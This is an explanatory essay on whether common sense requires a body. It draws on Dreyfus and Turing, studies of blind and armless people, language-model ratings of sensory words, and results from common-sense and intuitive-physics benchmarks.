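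The argument that common sense needs a body starts from perception. Dreyfus argued that our expectation about a whole can settle what its details are, whereas a computer has to start from definite details and build up. Someone who expects water but gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first. Once they think of milk, they recognize the taste and can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Similarly, a hazy film looks like dust on an apple we take to be wax, and like moisture on one we take to be fresh.

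Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that these expectations come from bodily skill. Learner drivers follow rules slowly and consciously until they can drive without thinking about the rules. A person who knows how to feel silk moves the hand in a certain way and expects a certain sensation. Skills also carry over between parts of the body, so people can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye without comparing lists of features.

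Needs also affect what people notice. A person who comes in soaked by rain notices the towel and the radiator and ignores the number of books on the shelf. Dreyfus argued that a programmer can't reproduce this with a list of objectives, because human concerns shape what people notice in the first place and become only as precise as the situation demands. A program without a body or concerns would need somebody to write down every fact about the room and rules for deciding which facts matter.

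Dreyfus's conclusion was narrower than his book's title suggests. He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body out of parts sufficiently like human ones, but he doubted that a digital computer could control one. Even this doubt was mainly about "heuristic" programs, whose rules a programmer writes. He noted that a digital computer can also simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, which is not a heuristic program. Today's language models are closer to those networks. They learn from examples, so much of what Dreyfus wrote about rules does not apply to them, but his points about bodies and needs still do.

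### Turing's replies in advance

Twenty-two years earlier, Turing had answered a version of the argument about rules. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every case. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a faulty traffic light might show both. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can follow consciously, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Complete laws may govern people's behaviour even if they have no complete set of rules of conduct. A trained neural network is similar, because its arithmetic determines every output although nobody wrote a rule about traffic lights into it.

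Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The machine would have no legs, so it couldn't fetch coal, for example, and it might not have eyes either. He thought its teachers need not worry much about this, because Helen Keller's example showed that education can take place if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other". Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand.

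Keller's life is good evidence that a person can acquire common sense with very little experience of sight or hearing. But she had hands, touch, smell and hunger, and learned through them, so her example does little to show that a mind can do without a body. Dreyfus could have accepted it without changing his argument. Turing was undecided. At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" he described two ways to start, teaching machines an abstract activity such as chess or giving them "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching them English, and suggested trying both.

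Speech recognition has since tested part of the argument that common sense needs a body. In the late 1960s, machines could distinguish between 20 and 100 sound patterns, and failed beyond that. Dreyfus thought they failed because they could not use the meaning of a whole sentence to interpret its parts, which he believed a computer could not do without a body. Phones now transcribe ordinary speech using the context of the whole sentence. "Piece" and "peace" sound the same, so if the other words make "piece" 500 times as likely as "peace", a program can write "piece" with 99.8% confidence. Speech recognition does depend on context, as Dreyfus said, but a program can use that context without a body.

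### What people blind from birth know about animals

Studies of people who lack one sense or one set of limbs can show which parts of bodily experience common sense depends on. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two sighted groups, 20 people in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, blind participants and the sighted laboratory group sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then measured how closely the two groups' results agreed.

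They also scored how easily sighted people put each feature into words. The score is higher when people use fewer different words and agree on them more.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour, the easiest feature to describe. If blind people simply remembered what sighted people tell them, the groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For instance, blind participants gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

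Blind people's inferences were less reliable for finer distinctions. Only sighted people put gorillas, bears and sloths in a different shape group from pigs and sheep. When participants ranked 13 animals by size, the average order was nearly identical in every group, but individual blind people's agreement with the online group averaged 50%, compared with 81% for sighted people in the laboratory. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people both knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

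Colour may be a special case. In a published reply titled *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This is plausible, because people rarely mention that a crow is black. If they are right, the low agreement on colour reflects what people leave out of conversation, and doesn't show that words cannot convey colour.

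Experience handling objects also affects how people gesture about them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people used silent gestures to convey words. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but about as often for objects that people do handle, such as a banana.

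People don't need to see animals to know roughly what they look like. The studies of blind people leave open whether people need a body, because every blind participant could move about and touch things. Their brains may also have adapted to blindness. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people blind from birth. Sighted people may therefore get the same knowledge in a different way, but the fact that blind people have it shows that sight is not necessary.

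### Understanding gestures without arms

Dreyfus emphasized skills that people acquire by doing things. Some psychologists have made the related claim that people understand a movement they see by unconsciously imitating it in their own motor system. People born without arms cannot do this for arm movements. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people.

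People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless the position ahead would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had treated this bias as a sign of unconscious imitation, but people who had never moved an arm showed it too.

The same two researchers later revised part of their conclusion. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born without typical upper limbs, including five from their earlier work, with 27 other people. In one test, viewers watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar. They saw each action in 14 successively longer clips, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and could guess after each one. An action counted as recognised at the first clip from which all their answers were correct. Those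 without typical upper limbs needed a median of 4.3 clips and the others 4.7, so they did not need to see more of the action.

Another test showed the actor only as 12 moving dots at the main joints. The table gives the median number of actions that viewers recognised, out of 20 of each kind.

| Viewers | Arm actions | Other actions, such as walking backward |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
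| 27 other people | 14 | 17 |

An eighth participant, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised more than 19 out of 20 arm actions on average when they watched an ordinary film of an actor miming them, so the actions themselves were not hard to recognise.

People can therefore recognise an action they have never performed when they see it clearly, but having performed it seems to help when the picture is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza expect a similar benefit in daily life when an action is unfamiliar or partly hidden. The group was small and its members differed a lot, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A robot with cameras but no arms might also struggle with poor views, and its engineers could try to compensate by training it on more of them.

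### Rating roses without a nose

Language models have no body at all, unlike people who lack sight or arms. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people, using about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. For example, a rater might judge how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

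Four models rated the words under the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings were less similar to an individual person's than another person's ratings were. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence that the model's were less similar, which means the model did about as well as a second person.

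| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Body movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Every success on the scales for the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Training on images seems to be part of the reason. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each scale correlates with vision in people's ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on the more visual scales, and this relationship explained about 70% of the variation in the gains. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

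However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and the companies had published too little for anyone to isolate their effect. The results for taste suggest that other differences mattered too. GPT-3.5 resembled individual people less than another person did, by 2.79 standard deviations, while GPT-4 fell short by only 0.05. Photographs of food may have helped a little, but GPT-4 was also a much better language model.

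Movement was the hardest area. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe such movements, so text contains little about them, or that these concepts may depend more on bodily experience. The data don't show which explanation is right. But GPT-4's ratings for hands and arms matched a person's as closely as another person's did, so a machine without arms can learn how people use theirs. This knowledge is limited, since a model can know that people knead dough with their hands without being able to knead it.

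The argument that common sense needs a body also has defenders today. In the podcast discussion *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Subutai Ahmad of the company Numenta describes the cortex as roughly 100,000 small units that each receive sensory input, send output to the motor system and constantly update their own model of the world. Doug Burger gives the example of a person who repairs an uneven basement step and stumbles the next time down, but whose brain has learned the new timing by the third or fourth time. Nicolò Fusi notes that training on a lot of text about falling cups lets a language model predict that a cup will fall when an arm knocks it off a table. Ahmad sees large differences between brains and language models, but his company is trying to build what it learns from the brain into AI, so he evidently doesn't regard those differences as a barrier to digital machines.

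### Scores on common-sense tests

The older written tests hardly separate good models from people any more. The task in HellaSwag, from 2019, is to choose the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday event. WinoGrande, from the same year, has sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big", where the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". SimpleBench uses trick questions about everyday situations. In a typical one, somebody puts a marble in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, then moves the cup to the fridge, and the correct answer is that the marble is still on the table.

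| Test | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | BERT, 2019: 47.3% | GPT-4, 2023: 95.3% |
| WinoGrande | 94% | RoBERTa, 2019: 79.1% | GPT-4, 2023: 87.5% |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | o1-preview, 2024: 41.7% | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025: 76.4% |

The human score on SimpleBench is an average over only nine people. The gap between people and models on that test shrank from 42 points to 7 in about 14 months, so trick questions are weak evidence for any claim about what digital machines lack. The scores from late 2025 are already old for this field.

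Learning physical intuition from video proved harder. Researchers borrowed their test from studies of infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. For example, two films might show a ball rolling behind a screen. When the screen drops, the ball is there in one film and gone in the other. A video model predicts each frame, and its prediction error serves as a measure of surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that a model that has learned how the physical world works should have a lower surprise score on the possible film.

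*IntPhys 2* (2025) uses varied virtual scenes to test people and models on four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. People were almost always right. Most of the models tested that year scored around 50%, which is what guessing would give.

Robots face a harder test because they have to act on what they know. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, and the winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The organisers had collected 10,000 demonstrations from people who steered the same simulated robot by remote control, so the robot's body was good enough for the tasks and the program controlling it was responsible for the shortfall. The human operators also worked without most of the body's senses, since the robot relayed little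 or no touch.

### Why a low or high score can mislead

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised the answers to half the questions and gets 60% of the others right scores 80%. Researchers can address this by writing new questions or keeping the test secret, and a fall in the score on new questions roughly shows how much the model had memorised.

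Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can link "lions" with "predators" without understanding who ate whom. Videos have similar shortcuts in their appearance or style of movement. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a test called MVP, in which Krojer and colleagues countered these shortcuts by pairing nearly identical videos that have the same question but opposite answers. A model earns credit only if it gets both right, so a program that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. People scored 92.9% on MVP, and the best openly available model of 2025 scored 40.2%.

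Low scores can also mislead. Many models that accept video look at about one frame per second, so they may not detect that a ball vanished for half a second. A person who saw only those frames would miss it too. The failure comes from the frame rate, which a programmer can raise by using more computation.

Blaming a stubborn failure on digital hardware or the lack of a body is risky, as results on the original IntPhys test, the predecessor of *IntPhys 2*, show. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting the missing parts of a video in an abstract internal code, scored 98% on it. Models that predicted the pixels themselves, and language models that accept video, scored much closer to chance. The difference came from what the models had learned to predict. All of them ran on digital chips and none had a body, so neither fact can explain why some failed.

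The same reasoning applies to the written tests. BERT and GPT-4 both ran on digital chips, so BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag reflected its size and training rather than a limit of digital hardware. One success refutes the claim that digital machines can't do a task, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers, but repeated failures don't prove the claim, because a later model may have better data or a better way of learning. A success refutes the claim only for that task, so a high score on HellaSwag doesn't settle whether a digital robot could tidy a kitchen.

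*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tested whether the kind of video matters by training a V-JEPA model on recordings from cameras worn by three young children. The model did not do significantly better on *IntPhys 2*, but it had only a tiny fraction of the usual amount of training data. The model may have needed more video, or perhaps children learn physics partly by pushing, dropping and grabbing things, as Dreyfus would have expected.

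A direct test would use two copies of one network. The first would learn by controlling a robot, and the second would learn from all of the robot's sensor recordings without choosing any of the movements. If only the first copy learned that objects don't pass through one another, acting on the world would matter for that piece of common sense. The result wouldn't be evidence that common sense needs analog hardware, because both copies would run on the same digital chips.
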